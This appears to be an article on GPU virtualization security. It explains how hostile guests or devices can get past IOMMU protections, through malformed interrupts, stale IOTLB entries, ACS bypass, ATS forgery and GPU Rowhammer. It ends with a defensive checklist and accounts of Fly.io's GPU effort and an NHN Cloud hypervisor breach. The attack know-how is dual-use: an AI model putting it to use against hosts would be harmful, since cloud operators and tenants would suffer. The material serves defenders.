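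Pék and colleagues then found an attack that worked even with DMA remapping, interrupt remapping and x2APIC mode all enabled. They wrote a fuzzer that made a guest's network card send malformed interrupt messages. The chipset correctly rejected some of these, but it also reported a system error. That report reached one of the host's CPUs as a non-maskable interrupt (NMI), which software cannot postpone. The chipset had raised the NMI itself, so the IOMMU had no requester ID to check.

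The result depended on how the host's kernel handled NMIs. In one configuration the host halted. In others it could log what looked like a motherboard fault, and the operator might replace working hardware. The researchers also considered whether an attacker could use the NMI to run code on the host, but thought it would be difficult because NMI handlers don't modify the interrupted program's saved registers.

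The flaw, CVE-2013-3495, affected Intel machines with system error reporting enabled, which is typical of servers. An operator could turn off all error reports from the memory controller, but this would hide real faults too. A narrower fix suppressed only the type of error that malformed messages cause, but developers had to write a new patch for each chipset. Servers need error reports to detect failing hardware, but a guest that can trigger an error can sometimes use the report to crash the host. The configuration writes that crashed hosts in Rajapaksha's later fuzzing pose the same problem.

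### Stale translations

Reading a translation table from memory is slow, so the IOMMU keeps recent translations in a cache called the IOTLB (I/O translation lookaside buffer). When the host removes a translation from the table, the cached copy remains usable until software flushes it. Linux has two ways of flushing cached translations for devices that the host's own drivers control.

| | Strict mode | Deferred mode, the usual default |
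|---|---|---|
| When Linux flushes | Immediately after removing a mapping | After 10 milliseconds or about 250 removals, whichever comes first |
| What it flushes | Only the translations it has just removed | The whole IOTLB |
| Weakness | A planted translation can survive for hours | A device can briefly use memory that the host has taken back |
| Cost | A flush for every removal, each taking several thousand CPU cycles | Much lower, because one flush covers many removals |

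In *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability*, Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues demonstrated the weakness of deferred mode on an emulated machine running Linux 6.4. They modified an emulated network card so that it tried to reread buffers it had finished with. Linux had meanwhile given some of that memory to a disk controller. They had filled the disk with a recognizable value, and the network card repeatedly read that value.

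Other leaks happened because the IOMMU protects memory in pages of at least 4 KiB, and a network buffer can be much smaller. If two devices' buffers share a page, each device can read the other's data, and strict mode doesn't prevent this.

The researchers proposed a hardware change that would immediately mark a cached translation as unusable and postpone the slower flush. In their emulator, this gave 12.7% higher throughput than strict mode, which makes strict mode about 11% slower than the proposed fix. The gap between strict and ordinary deferred mode is presumably at least as large, since deferred mode does less work each time a mapping is removed. They found that the modes ranked in the same order in the emulator as on real hardware, but an operator would need to measure the exact slowdown on their own servers.

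Strict mode has its own weakness. In *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (2017), Zhu, Kim and colleagues used it to hide malicious code on NVIDIA GPUs. One version of their attack altered the host's GPU driver. Another replaced the microcode on a small processor that normally manages switching between programs on a Tesla C2075. Either way, the GPU could write to system memory and give an ordinary process administrator rights.

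An enabled IOMMU would normally block those writes. Zhu and colleagues got around it by erasing a malicious translation from the page table, where a security tool might have found it, but leaving the cached copy in the IOTLB. Strict mode flushes only the translations that a driver has just removed, so the malicious one stayed cached until other traffic evicted it.

| Network activity on the host | How long the planted translation lasted |
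|---|---|
| An idle remote login | More than 24 hours |
| Web radio at 130 kilobits per second | One hour |
| Video at 2 megabits per second | One minute |

The attack kept the translation cached for ten hours during the radio test by having the GPU use it regularly. The attack failed at a higher video quality. It also failed in deferred mode, which flushes the whole cache, but an attacker with control of the kernel could switch Linux to strict mode by changing a single variable.

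The attacker first had to load a module into the host's kernel, and anyone who can do that already controls the host, so this was not a guest-to-host escape. The benefit to the attacker was stealth. When cleaning up after an escape, an operator should restart the host and cut the GPU's power, since deleting the attacker's software might leave the GPU with access to memory. NVIDIA has required signed microcode since its Maxwell generation, which makes the microcode version of the attack much harder. Zhu and colleagues note that unsigned code cannot access physical memory from most of the small processors in the later Pascal GPUs.

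Passthrough guests are less exposed to stale translations than host devices are, because their memory normally stays mapped while they run and VFIO flushes the IOTLB before returning any of it to the host. Mediated designs such as GVT-g instead map guest pages through the same kernel interface as ordinary host drivers. In deferred mode, the IOMMU may let the GPU reach such a page for up to 10 milliseconds after the host has released it. A guest could exploit this only if the host had also left the page in the GPU's own page tables.

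### Traffic between devices below a switch

A PCI Express switch that bypasses the IOMMU can let one guest reach another guest's device.

Suppose guests A and B each have a device below the same switch, and the registers of B's device begin at bus address 0x90000000. Guest A has ordinary memory at guest physical address 0x90000000 and tells its GPU to write there. The switch receives the request before the IOMMU can translate the address to guest A's memory. Because the address matches a device below the switch, the switch delivers the write to B's device. This can happen by accident, and a hostile guest could do it deliberately to control B's device.

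Access Control Services (ACS) are a set of controls in switch ports and some other PCI Express hardware. Three of them matter here:

- **Request redirection** sends traffic between devices up to the IOMMU, which checks it like any other request.
- **Source validation** rejects a request if the bus number in its requester ID doesn't belong below that port.
- **Translation blocking** rejects requests that a device has marked as already translated.

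Source validation checks only the bus number, so if a GPU labels one virtual function's request with the ID of another on the same bus, the request still passes.

Linux checks for these controls when it sorts devices into IOMMU groups. It makes exceptions for hardware that lacks ACS but isolates devices in some other way, usually because the manufacturer has confirmed that isolation.

The "ACS override" patch, an unofficial kernel change that many people use on home computers, adds a boot option that makes Linux treat ports as if they had ACS. Linux then puts the devices in separate groups, and VFIO will assign them to different guests. The patch doesn't change how the switch routes requests, so in the example above, the write would still reach guest B's device.

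That may be acceptable to someone who controls both guests and wants to put a graphics card in one of them, but it is not acceptable for tenants who don't trust each other. It is safer to move the card to another slot, use a server with ACS, or give every device in the group to the same guest.

Redirection slows transfers between GPUs because the data has to go up to the IOMMU and back. Administrators who tune servers for machine learning therefore sometimes turn ACS off. This can be safe on a server with a single user, but the operator should check the setting before renting the server's GPUs to different tenants.

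### Address Translation Services

With Address Translation Services (ATS), a device keeps its own cache of translations. For example, a GPU might request a translation of 0x1000 from the IOMMU, receive the host address 0x12345000, and store it. To access that page again, the GPU sends a request for 0x12345000 and marks it as translated. The IOMMU lets the request through without looking up the address again. This saves time for devices that use a lot of memory, and it can let GPUs exchange data directly through a switch.

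However, when a device marks a request as translated, the IOMMU doesn't check that the address is one it supplied. A malicious device could therefore mark a request for any host physical address as translated, and read or write memory belonging to the host or another guest. The device also has to discard a cached translation when the host removes the mapping, but a malicious device could falsely confirm that it had done so and keep using the translation.

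ATS is therefore safe only if the device follows the rules no matter what its guest does. A guest's administrator can control a GPU's page tables and commands, but should not be able to use them to mark requests as translated. Preventing this is up to the GPU's hardware and firmware, which outsiders usually can't inspect. A flaw in either could expose all system memory even if every IOMMU table were correct.

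*Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell et al., 2019) surveyed weaknesses in how operating systems use the IOMMU, including ATS. The test device could send any PCI Express packet, but a hostile guest would first have to make a commercial GPU send forged ones.

Linux no longer enables ATS for devices on external ports, such as Thunderbolt, if the server's firmware identifies those ports. This restriction doesn't cover a GPU in an ordinary slot. An administrator who doesn't need ATS can turn it off for the whole host with a kernel option, or use ACS translation blocking to reject marked requests at the port.

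### The iommu=pt option and devices that return to the host

The Linux boot option iommu=pt turns off address translation for devices that the host's own drivers control. Those devices can then reach all of system memory, and the host avoids the overhead of creating and removing mappings. The "pt" stands for pass-through, a name that has caused confusion because the option has nothing to do with assigning a GPU to a guest.

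The iommu=pt option doesn't lift the restriction on devices assigned to guests. When VFIO takes over a device, it replaces the host's default configuration with a table that maps only the guest's memory. The IOMMU enforces this table with or without the option.

On a host that shares a GPU, though, the host's driver keeps the physical function, so iommu=pt applies to it. With a mediated virtual GPU or API forwarding, that setting removes the only limit the IOMMU places on the card. With SR-IOV, it increases the danger if the GPU mistakenly sends a guest's request under the physical function's ID.

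The host is also at risk when it takes back a device from a guest that has shut down. Pék and colleagues describe a guest that leaves a device continuously sending requests to addresses that belong to the host. The IOMMU blocks these requests while the guest owns the device, and the host should reset the device before changing the IOMMU's table. If it can't, perhaps because the device doesn't support a function-level reset, the requests continue and begin to overwrite the host's memory as soon as the host's table takes effect. With iommu=pt, that table covers all of the host's memory.

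The researchers had a related problem with their first test computer, whose chipset didn't support an IOMMU. Xen and KVM both refused at first to assign the network card to a guest. After a BIOS update, KVM allowed it, because the new BIOS reported IOMMU support and KVM didn't check the chipset. They moved their tests to another machine, but an administrator might easily have taken KVM's acceptance as proof that the computer was now secure.

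The safest policy is never to return a tenant's GPU to a host driver. An operator can leave it attached to VFIO between guests and reset it there. Requests may still be running on the card, which is another reason to cut its power before a host driver uses it.

Restarting the host also leaves a gap in protection before the operating system sets up the IOMMU. Rajapaksha and colleagues cite earlier work in which a malicious device altered the IOMMU's tables in memory during this gap. A hostile tenant who had managed to change a GPU's firmware could try the same. Some servers' firmware can turn on DMA protection before the operating system starts.

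### Memory that drivers share on purpose

An IOMMU cannot block access to memory that a device needs in order to work. A network driver, for example, has to share packet buffers and the lists of their addresses with the device. If the driver uses values from this memory without checking them, a malicious device can use those values to attack the driver.

For *Thunderclap*, Markettos and colleagues built a device that behaved like a working Intel network card but also searched the memory it could reach for useful data. They connected it to computers running macOS, FreeBSD and Linux with the IOMMU enabled, and bypassed the IOMMU's protection within seconds.

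On macOS, the researchers read unencrypted traffic from a VPN that was using a different network card. macOS gave all devices the same IOMMU table, so each device could read the others' buffers. They also found that macOS kept a function's address in the same page as packet data. They replaced the address, which made the kernel call a function of their choice and gave them a root shell.

Apple, Microsoft and Intel released updates that addressed some of these problems. Linux added bounce buffers, which are separate pages used only for exchanging data with an untrusted device. The kernel copies data between these pages and its own memory, so the device can't read other data stored nearby. But copying takes time, and it doesn't help if the driver then uses a bad value from the copied data.

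The researchers describe assigning devices to guests as "a related but distinct problem". Under passthrough, the guest owns both the shared memory and the driver that uses it, so a hostile guest administrator gains nothing by attacking that driver.

With SR-IOV or a mediated virtual GPU, the host runs a driver that exchanges messages with the GPU's firmware. A guest that gained control of the firmware, or of the memory holding those messages, could attack the host's kernel without making any request that the IOMMU would block. Recent research on GPU memory has demonstrated such an attack on a host driver, but not from a guest.

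### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Rowhammer is a weakness in memory chips that store each bit as an electrical charge. Repeatedly reading one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until some bits change, so a program can alter data it has no permission to write. Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary system memory for more than a decade, and in 2025 the GPUHammer attack changed bits in the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000.

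Hu, Brown and colleagues note in *GDDRHammer* that GPUHammer produced just eight bit flips across four banks of memory on the only card tested. GPUHammer used these flips to make machine-learning models less accurate. Four attacks published in 2026 went further by changing the GPU's own page tables, which NVIDIA's driver stores in GPU memory. A program that controls those tables can read and write anything on the card. The IOMMU becomes important because page-table entries can also refer to system memory.

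| Attack | GPUs with changed bits | Most serious result | With the IOMMU enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Less accurate machine-learning models | No attack on system memory |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Full access to system memory | Blocks the published route to system memory |
| GeForge | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | Administrator rights on the host | Blocks the published route to system memory |
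| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Administrator rights on the host | Still works |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Administrator rights on the host, even with error correction | One version still works |

Wan reports in *GeForge* that host memory is accessible only without an IOMMU. Schneier (2026) notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the IOMMU is disabled by default in the BIOS. Enabling it would stop both GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching arbitrary system memory, but an attacker could still read and change other programs' data on the GPU.

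*GPUBreach* got past an enabled IOMMU by attacking memory that the driver shares with the GPU, as *Thunderclap* had done with network cards. NVIDIA's driver receives messages from the GPU System Processor through a queue in system memory. It used a length from this queue without checking that the message would fit in its buffer. By changing the length, the researchers made the driver overwrite other kernel memory, which they used to gain administrator rights.

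The researchers found dozens of other places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. The flaw was present in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The attack also worked on two cards where the researchers simulated the changed bits because they couldn't produce real ones. Better checks in the driver would close this route to the host, even without a fix to the memory chips.

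Until recently, ECC memory was enough to stop these attacks. On the A6000, it can correct one changed bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. Three changed bits can look like a single error, and the GPU then "corrects" the wrong bit and continues. Earlier attacks changed too few bits for this to matter.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) changed between about 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four GPU models with ECC off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. On an A6000 with ECC on, they found 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one triple error that it missed.

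The one error that ECC missed was enough to gain administrator rights on the host even with the IOMMU enabled, using the same driver flaw as *GPUBreach*. Finding a suitable error took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. When ECC did detect an error, the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough to attack the host only if the IOMMU was off.

None of these attacks appears to have crossed from a guest to its host. *GPUBreach* describes workstations and containers, where the attacker's program uses the host's own GPU driver. Lin and colleagues used cloud GPUs for three of their four models, but their successful attack with ECC and the IOMMU enabled ran on a local, single-tenant machine.

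Under passthrough, the same attack would damage the guest's own driver. An ordinary user of the guest might become its administrator, but the administrator already controls the GPU's page tables and would gain no new access to system memory. The IOMMU would still confine the card to that guest's memory.

Sharing a GPU is riskier because several guests' data is on the same memory chips and the host's driver receives messages from the card. *GPUBreach* notes that its method doesn't apply when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, because NVIDIA disables unified memory there, which lets the CPU and GPU use the same addresses. The method needs unified memory to put page tables in the right place. Disabling it doesn't prevent bit flips, so another method might still work.

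A tenant could also use Rowhammer simply to disrupt service. On the A6000 with ECC enabled, Lin and colleagues caused about 23.5 uncorrectable errors a day, or one every 1.02 hours. Each error stops all work on the GPU until someone resets it. If recovery takes 0.3 hours, the card is unavailable for

0.3 ÷ (1.02 + 0.3) = 22.7% of the time.

The damage can also outlast the tenant. After each such error, the GPU permanently replaces the affected row with a spare, and each bank has only eight spares. Within 18 hours, the researchers had used up one bank's spares and the card reported that it was eligible for replacement. A hostile passthrough tenant could do the same to an operator's card.

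Lin and colleagues saw no changed bits on the cards they tested with HBM (the memory in many data centre GPUs) or GDDR6X, or on newer cards with GDDR6, but they warn that future methods might succeed on these cards. On the affected cards, ECC is still worth having because it makes attacks slower and easier to notice, even though it reduces memory capacity by 6.25% and can slow the card by up to 10%.

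### Configuration checklist

| What to do | Where it applies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Enable the IOMMU in the server's firmware and in the kernel, and confirm that the chipset supports it | All modes | Many systems leave it off, and a BIOS can report support that the chipset lacks |
| Enable interrupt remapping and, on Intel servers, x2APIC mode | Passthrough and SR-IOV | A guest could otherwise send forged interrupts to the host |
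| Leave VFIO's options for unsafe interrupts and for running without an IOMMU turned off | Passthrough and SR-IOV | They allow assignment on machines that can't contain the device |
| Install chipset fixes for error reporting, and test how the host responds to device errors | Passthrough and SR-IOV | Malformed interrupt messages have halted hosts |
| Keep different tenants' devices in different IOMMU groups, without the ACS override patch | Passthrough and SR-IOV | A switch may deliver one guest's requests to another guest's device |
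| Check that ACS redirection is on after any performance tuning | Servers with several GPUs | Direct transfers between GPUs bypass the IOMMU |
| Turn ATS off unless the workload needs it and the vendor can explain how the GPU prevents forged requests | Passthrough and SR-IOV | The IOMMU doesn't look up requests marked as translated |
| Avoid iommu=pt if a host driver shares the GPU among guests | SR-IOV, mediated virtual GPUs and API forwarding | The physical function could reach all of system memory |
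| Consider strict invalidation, after measuring its cost | Mediated virtual GPUs | Deferred mode leaves released pages accessible for up to 10 milliseconds |
| Keep the card attached to VFIO between tenants, and cut its power before a host driver uses it | Passthrough | A device that is still sending requests could overwrite the host's memory |
| Turn on DMA protection in the server's firmware, if available | All modes | A compromised card could act before the operating system sets up the IOMMU |
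| Enable ECC on cards with GDDR6 memory, and investigate sudden rises in corrected errors or replaced rows | All modes | Both can be signs of a Rowhammer attack, although the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand |
| Install updates to the host's GPU driver promptly | SR-IOV, mediated virtual GPUs and API forwarding | The IOMMU can't block an attack through memory that the driver shares with the GPU |
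| After any compromise of the host, restart it and cut the GPU's power | All modes | Malicious microcode or cached translations could survive a software clean-up |

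## Two cloud operators: Fly.io and NHN Cloud

Fly.io runs a public cloud on its own hardware. When it added GPUs, it used passthrough, put GPU customers on separate servers and paid two outside firms to assess the result. The company's account of the project, *We Were Wrong About GPUs* (Ptacek, 2025), openly describes what these precautions cost. Much less is known about NHN Cloud, a South Korean provider. In December 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had exploited a flaw in an NVIDIA driver and that malicious code had reached its hypervisors.

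### Why Fly.io treated GPUs as hostile

A Fly.io customer supplies a container image, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. Most container systems run many containers on one Linux kernel. Fly.io instead starts a small virtual machine with its own kernel for each one, so a customer who takes over a kernel has taken over only their own. Fly.io normally uses the Firecracker hypervisor, but it ran GPU customers on Intel's Cloud Hypervisor, which has similar code and supports PCI passthrough.

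Ptacek calls a GPU "just about the worst case hardware peripheral". GPUs in one server often use DMA to exchange data with each other as well as with system memory. They also run any program the customer chooses, outside Fly.io's normal security boundary.

Fly.io therefore never ran GPU guests on the same servers as other guests. Ptacek doesn't list the attacks the company had in mind, but separation would limit the damage from most attacks that passthrough allows. If a guest crashed its host with a bad configuration write, or escaped through a gap in the IOMMU's protection, Fly.io's customers without GPUs would be on other machines.

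Using separate servers gave GPU customers little protection, because several of them could share a server and each card went to a new tenant when the last one left. Separate servers also don't stop an attacker who moves through the network or the provider's management software. Fly.io's orchestrator, flyd, which starts and stops guests, had to handle the GPU machines too.

Fly.io also commissioned two security assessments, from Atredis and Tetrel, which Ptacek describes as very large. They were expensive and took time, and a colleague was still writing them up in February 2025. Ptacek's account doesn't include any of the findings, so the assessments are good evidence that Fly.io took the risk seriously, but they don't show how well the defences worked.

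### What the precautions cost

Fly.io placed a guest on a GPU server only if the guest needed a GPU, and each server had only a few GPUs. Ptacek reports that these servers were "drastically less utilized" than ordinary ones but gives no figure.

Suppose a server has four GPUs and 64 processor cores, and each GPU guest uses eight cores. When all four GPUs are in use, 32 cores are still idle, and when only one is in use, 56 are idle. On a mixed server, the company could rent the idle cores to other customers.

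Idle GPUs cost even more. NHN Cloud's chief technology officer, Kim Tae-hyung, put the loss at $2.10 an hour for each idle H100, according to Digital Today's *NHN Cloud launches FactoryX AI full stack brand*. For a cluster of 1,000 H100s at 50% utilization, that comes to

500 × 8,760 hours × $2.10 = $9.2 million a year.

Fly.io knew that whole-card passthrough adds to such waste. On its blog, quoted by Willison (2024), the company wrote that in 2023 it thought the biggest GPU problem it could solve was "selling fractional A100 slices".

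### The failed attempt to share a GPU

NVIDIA recommended a standard cluster running Kubernetes, software that schedules containers across many machines. Fly.io's GPU customers would have shared a Linux kernel on such a cluster. NVIDIA's drivers work well in that arrangement, and Ptacek thinks Fly.io could have launched very quickly. But a customer who exploited a flaw in the kernel driver could have taken over the whole server.

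Fly.io could also have switched to a conventional hypervisor. NVIDIA suggested VMware, and Ptacek believes NVIDIA could have got virtual GPUs working on QEMU. He thinks Fly.io could probably have made QEMU secure enough too, but its guests would no longer have started in milliseconds, which was the product's main attraction.

Instead, the company spent months trying unsuccessfully to make NVIDIA's host drivers present virtual GPUs to guests on Cloud Hypervisor. At one point, its engineers edited the closed-source driver files so that the drivers would treat Cloud Hypervisor as QEMU.

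MIG, NVIDIA's hardware partitioning, didn't solve the problem. As far as Ptacek could tell, MIG gives the user an identifier for communicating with the host's driver, whereas passthrough needs a PCI device. NVIDIA's vGPU software can give a MIG partition to a guest, but Fly.io couldn't get virtual GPUs working on its hypervisor.

The failure probably made Fly.io's hosts safer. If the attempt had succeeded, every GPU server would have run the Virtual GPU Manager, which has recurring flaws. Anyone who edits a closed-source driver by hand may also have to repeat the work for each security update.

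An operator can also sell smaller amounts of GPU power without sharing cards by buying smaller cards. By August 2024, Fly.io's most popular GPU was the A10, the least powerful of the four models listed in *We're Cutting L40S Prices In Half*. But a small card still costs more than a thin slice of a large one, and Ptacek regretted that Fly.io couldn't offer developers something really cheap.

Security did not cause the product to fail. Ptacek estimates that it made Fly.io learn its lessons a couple of months later, and doubts that the product would have been a hit whatever the company had done. Most developers wanted a language model they could call over the internet, and customers doing serious AI work wanted clusters of H100s. A customer reported in *GPU migration*, a thread on Fly.io's forum, an email announcing that the company would end its GPU service on 31 July 2026.

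### The breach at NHN Cloud

NHN Cloud had enough demand to keep all its GPUs "operating at 100 percent", according to its chief executive, Kim Dong-hoon, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *NHN Cloud sells out GPU resources, unveils AI brand 'FactoryX'*. The company runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, which opened in October 2023. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the centre serves about 200 institutions and commercial clients, and that NHN Cloud added NVIDIA B300 GPUs there in August 2026.

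The first known attempt to break in came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. NHN Cloud published a notice on its website on 6 December, although Lee (2026), in *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”*, dates it to the following day. Press reports of the notice agree on most of the main points:

- The attacker exploited a vulnerability in an NVIDIA GPU driver.
- The attacker got into a container in the Gwangju data centre.
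- NHN Cloud later found malicious code on hypervisors.
- Some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses.
- NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal information.

The company blocked two outside addresses, isolated the equipment the attacker had used as a relay, and revoked credentials that might have leaked. It also shut down the API of an operations-management tool after finding that the tool had been compromised, according to The Paper's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口* (2026). It reported the breach to the Korea Internet and Security Agency and began notifying affected customers.

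The reports differ on the extent of the damage. Faisal writes that the content of services on the affected virtual machines "had been exposed", whereas The Paper describes it only as at risk of exposure. The lack of a confirmed leak is little reassurance to customers, because someone who controls a hypervisor can normally read a guest's memory from outside, and the guest's own logs would not record it.

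### What NHN Cloud has not explained

By 7 December, NHN Cloud had not published a CVE number or a driver version. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) adds that nobody had named the malware or the attacker, or said what access the attacker needed. The description "an NVIDIA driver flaw" does little to identify the vulnerability, since NVIDIA's September bulletin alone listed 98 flaws in its display driver.

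The biggest gap is the route from the container to the hypervisors. KBY Technologies found no explanation of it in two English-language reports on the notice. TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* (2026), which relays a report by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, omits the container and describes the attacker using the driver flaw to break into the hypervisor itself. That may be a different account of the attack or just a shorter summary of the same notice.

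Even the first step is puzzling, because a GPU driver doesn't normally accept connections from the internet. To exploit a driver flaw from outside a container, an attacker usually first needs to run code that can send requests to the driver, or reach a service that passes their input to it. This attacker may have started as a customer, in another container on the same machine, or in some other way that the notice omits.

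None of the reports describes the attacker breaking a virtual GPU, SR-IOV or passthrough boundary, or explains how the affected servers attached GPUs to guests. NHN Cloud's brochure *유연하게, 안전하게 비즈니스에 힘이 되다* (2024) describes a cloud built on OpenStack, open-source software for managing virtual machines, storage and networks. OpenStack supports both passthrough and virtual GPUs, so this doesn't establish how the servers attached them.

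The Paper compares the breach to CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. NHN Cloud has blamed a driver, a separate component, and has not linked the breach to the toolkit.

### How a driver flaw could lead to a hypervisor

The danger depends on which kernel contains the vulnerable driver. The table lists four possible arrangements, all inferred from how such systems work. NHN Cloud has not confirmed any of them.

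| Where the container ran | What the driver flaw could give the attacker | What else they would need to control a hypervisor | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on a hypervisor host that uses NVIDIA's driver | The host's kernel | Nothing | Driver errors in the host's log just before the malware appears |
| In a guest with a passthrough GPU | The guest's kernel | A flaw in the hypervisor, another virtual device or the IOMMU's protection | A card attached to VFIO on the host, and a second vulnerability |
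| In a guest with an NVIDIA virtual GPU | The guest's kernel | A flaw in the Virtual GPU Manager, the GPU's firmware or another part of the host | Crashes in the manager, or malformed requests from one guest |
| On a separate machine used for operations | That machine's kernel | Credentials or a tool that can change hypervisors | Logins or commands from that machine to the hypervisors |

An attacker needs the fewest steps in the first arrangement. Containers share their host's kernel, and on a KVM host the hypervisor is part of that kernel, so one serious driver flaw could be enough. The container may have been the operator's own, since operators often run monitoring software in containers. A container that monitors GPUs needs access to NVIDIA's driver. The host would normally have that driver if it shared its GPUs, but not if it had assigned them all to guests.

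GCVE's *CVE-2024-0085* records a flaw of roughly this kind in NVIDIA's vGPU software. The flaw let unprivileged users carry out privileged operations on the host. NVIDIA fixed it in 2024, and there is no evidence that it played a part in Gwangju.

In the second arrangement, the attacker would still need an escape, perhaps one like PwnEscape that doesn't involve the GPU. In the third, the guest's and host's drivers might both contain the same vulnerable code, but the attacker would need a way to reach the host's copy from the guest.

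In the fourth arrangement, the attacker wouldn't need to break the boundary between guest and host. An operations tool may have permission to install software on every hypervisor, so an attacker who stole its credentials could use it to install malware. NHN Cloud shut the tool's interface and revoked credentials, which fits this explanation. But the attacker could also have taken over a hypervisor first and found the credentials there.

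Faisal and KBY Technologies both report more than one infected hypervisor, whereas The Paper implies there was only one. A container escape normally gives an attacker one host, so to infect several, the attacker would have to repeat the escape on each or move between them with shared credentials. Several infections would therefore make the management tool a more likely part of the route, but wouldn't show how the attacker reached it.

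### The evidence that would settle it

A CVE number from NHN Cloud would help most, because NVIDIA's entries usually identify the vulnerable component and sometimes the attacker's position. A flaw like CVE-2025-23284, which GCVE lists as a manager flaw that a malicious guest could trigger, would suggest a problem at the virtual GPU boundary. If the entry instead described the attacker as a local user on the host, that would suggest a shared kernel.

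Some flaws would be easy to rule out. For example, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24197* (2026) rates May's MIG flaw as a threat only to availability, so that flaw alone could not have let anyone into a container.

The CVE number alone wouldn't prove the route, because one CVE entry can cover both guest and host drivers. Investigators would also need to establish which driver each affected hypervisor had loaded, whether the container ran on the host or inside a guest, and who controlled the container. The Paper calls the container environment "internal", which could mean that it belonged to NHN Cloud or simply that it was inside the data centre.

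The order of events is just as important. If the management tool logged in to a hypervisor before the malware appeared there, the attacker probably came through the tool. If the host's kernel reported a fault in the NVIDIA driver first, an escape from a container is more likely. If the customers' outside traffic began after the infection, it may have come from malware that the attacker planted in their virtual machines from the hypervisor, but earlier traffic could mean that the attack began in one of those machines.

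Customers can check their records since 29 November for the two addresses that NHN Cloud published. KBY Technologies cautions that a match doesn't prove a compromise, and that finding no match doesn't rule one out, because the attacker may have used other addresses.

### What other operators can do now

Other operators can act without waiting for the CVE number. KBY Technologies recommends listing every host with an NVIDIA GPU, along with its driver version and who can start containers on it, then updating shared hosts first. It also suggests limiting outbound connections from GPU machines to those their work requires.

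On a hypervisor, the operator should also check whether any container can send requests to the host's GPU driver. Removing that access from containers that don't need it closes the shortest of the four routes. Containers that must use the driver are safer on machines that run no customers' guests.

Neither step protects against a compromised management tool. Dedicated servers like Fly.io's would not either, if the same credentials worked on all of them. Each GPU host should have its own credentials, with no permission to change other hosts, and management tools should not accept connections from customers' containers or guests.

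Updating is harder for a provider whose GPUs are all in use. Replacing a host's GPU driver usually requires stopping every program and guest that depends on it, and a full data centre has no spare GPUs to move them to. A provider that keeps a few GPU servers free can patch the others in turn, though Kim Tae-hyung estimates that each idle H100 costs $2.10 an hour.
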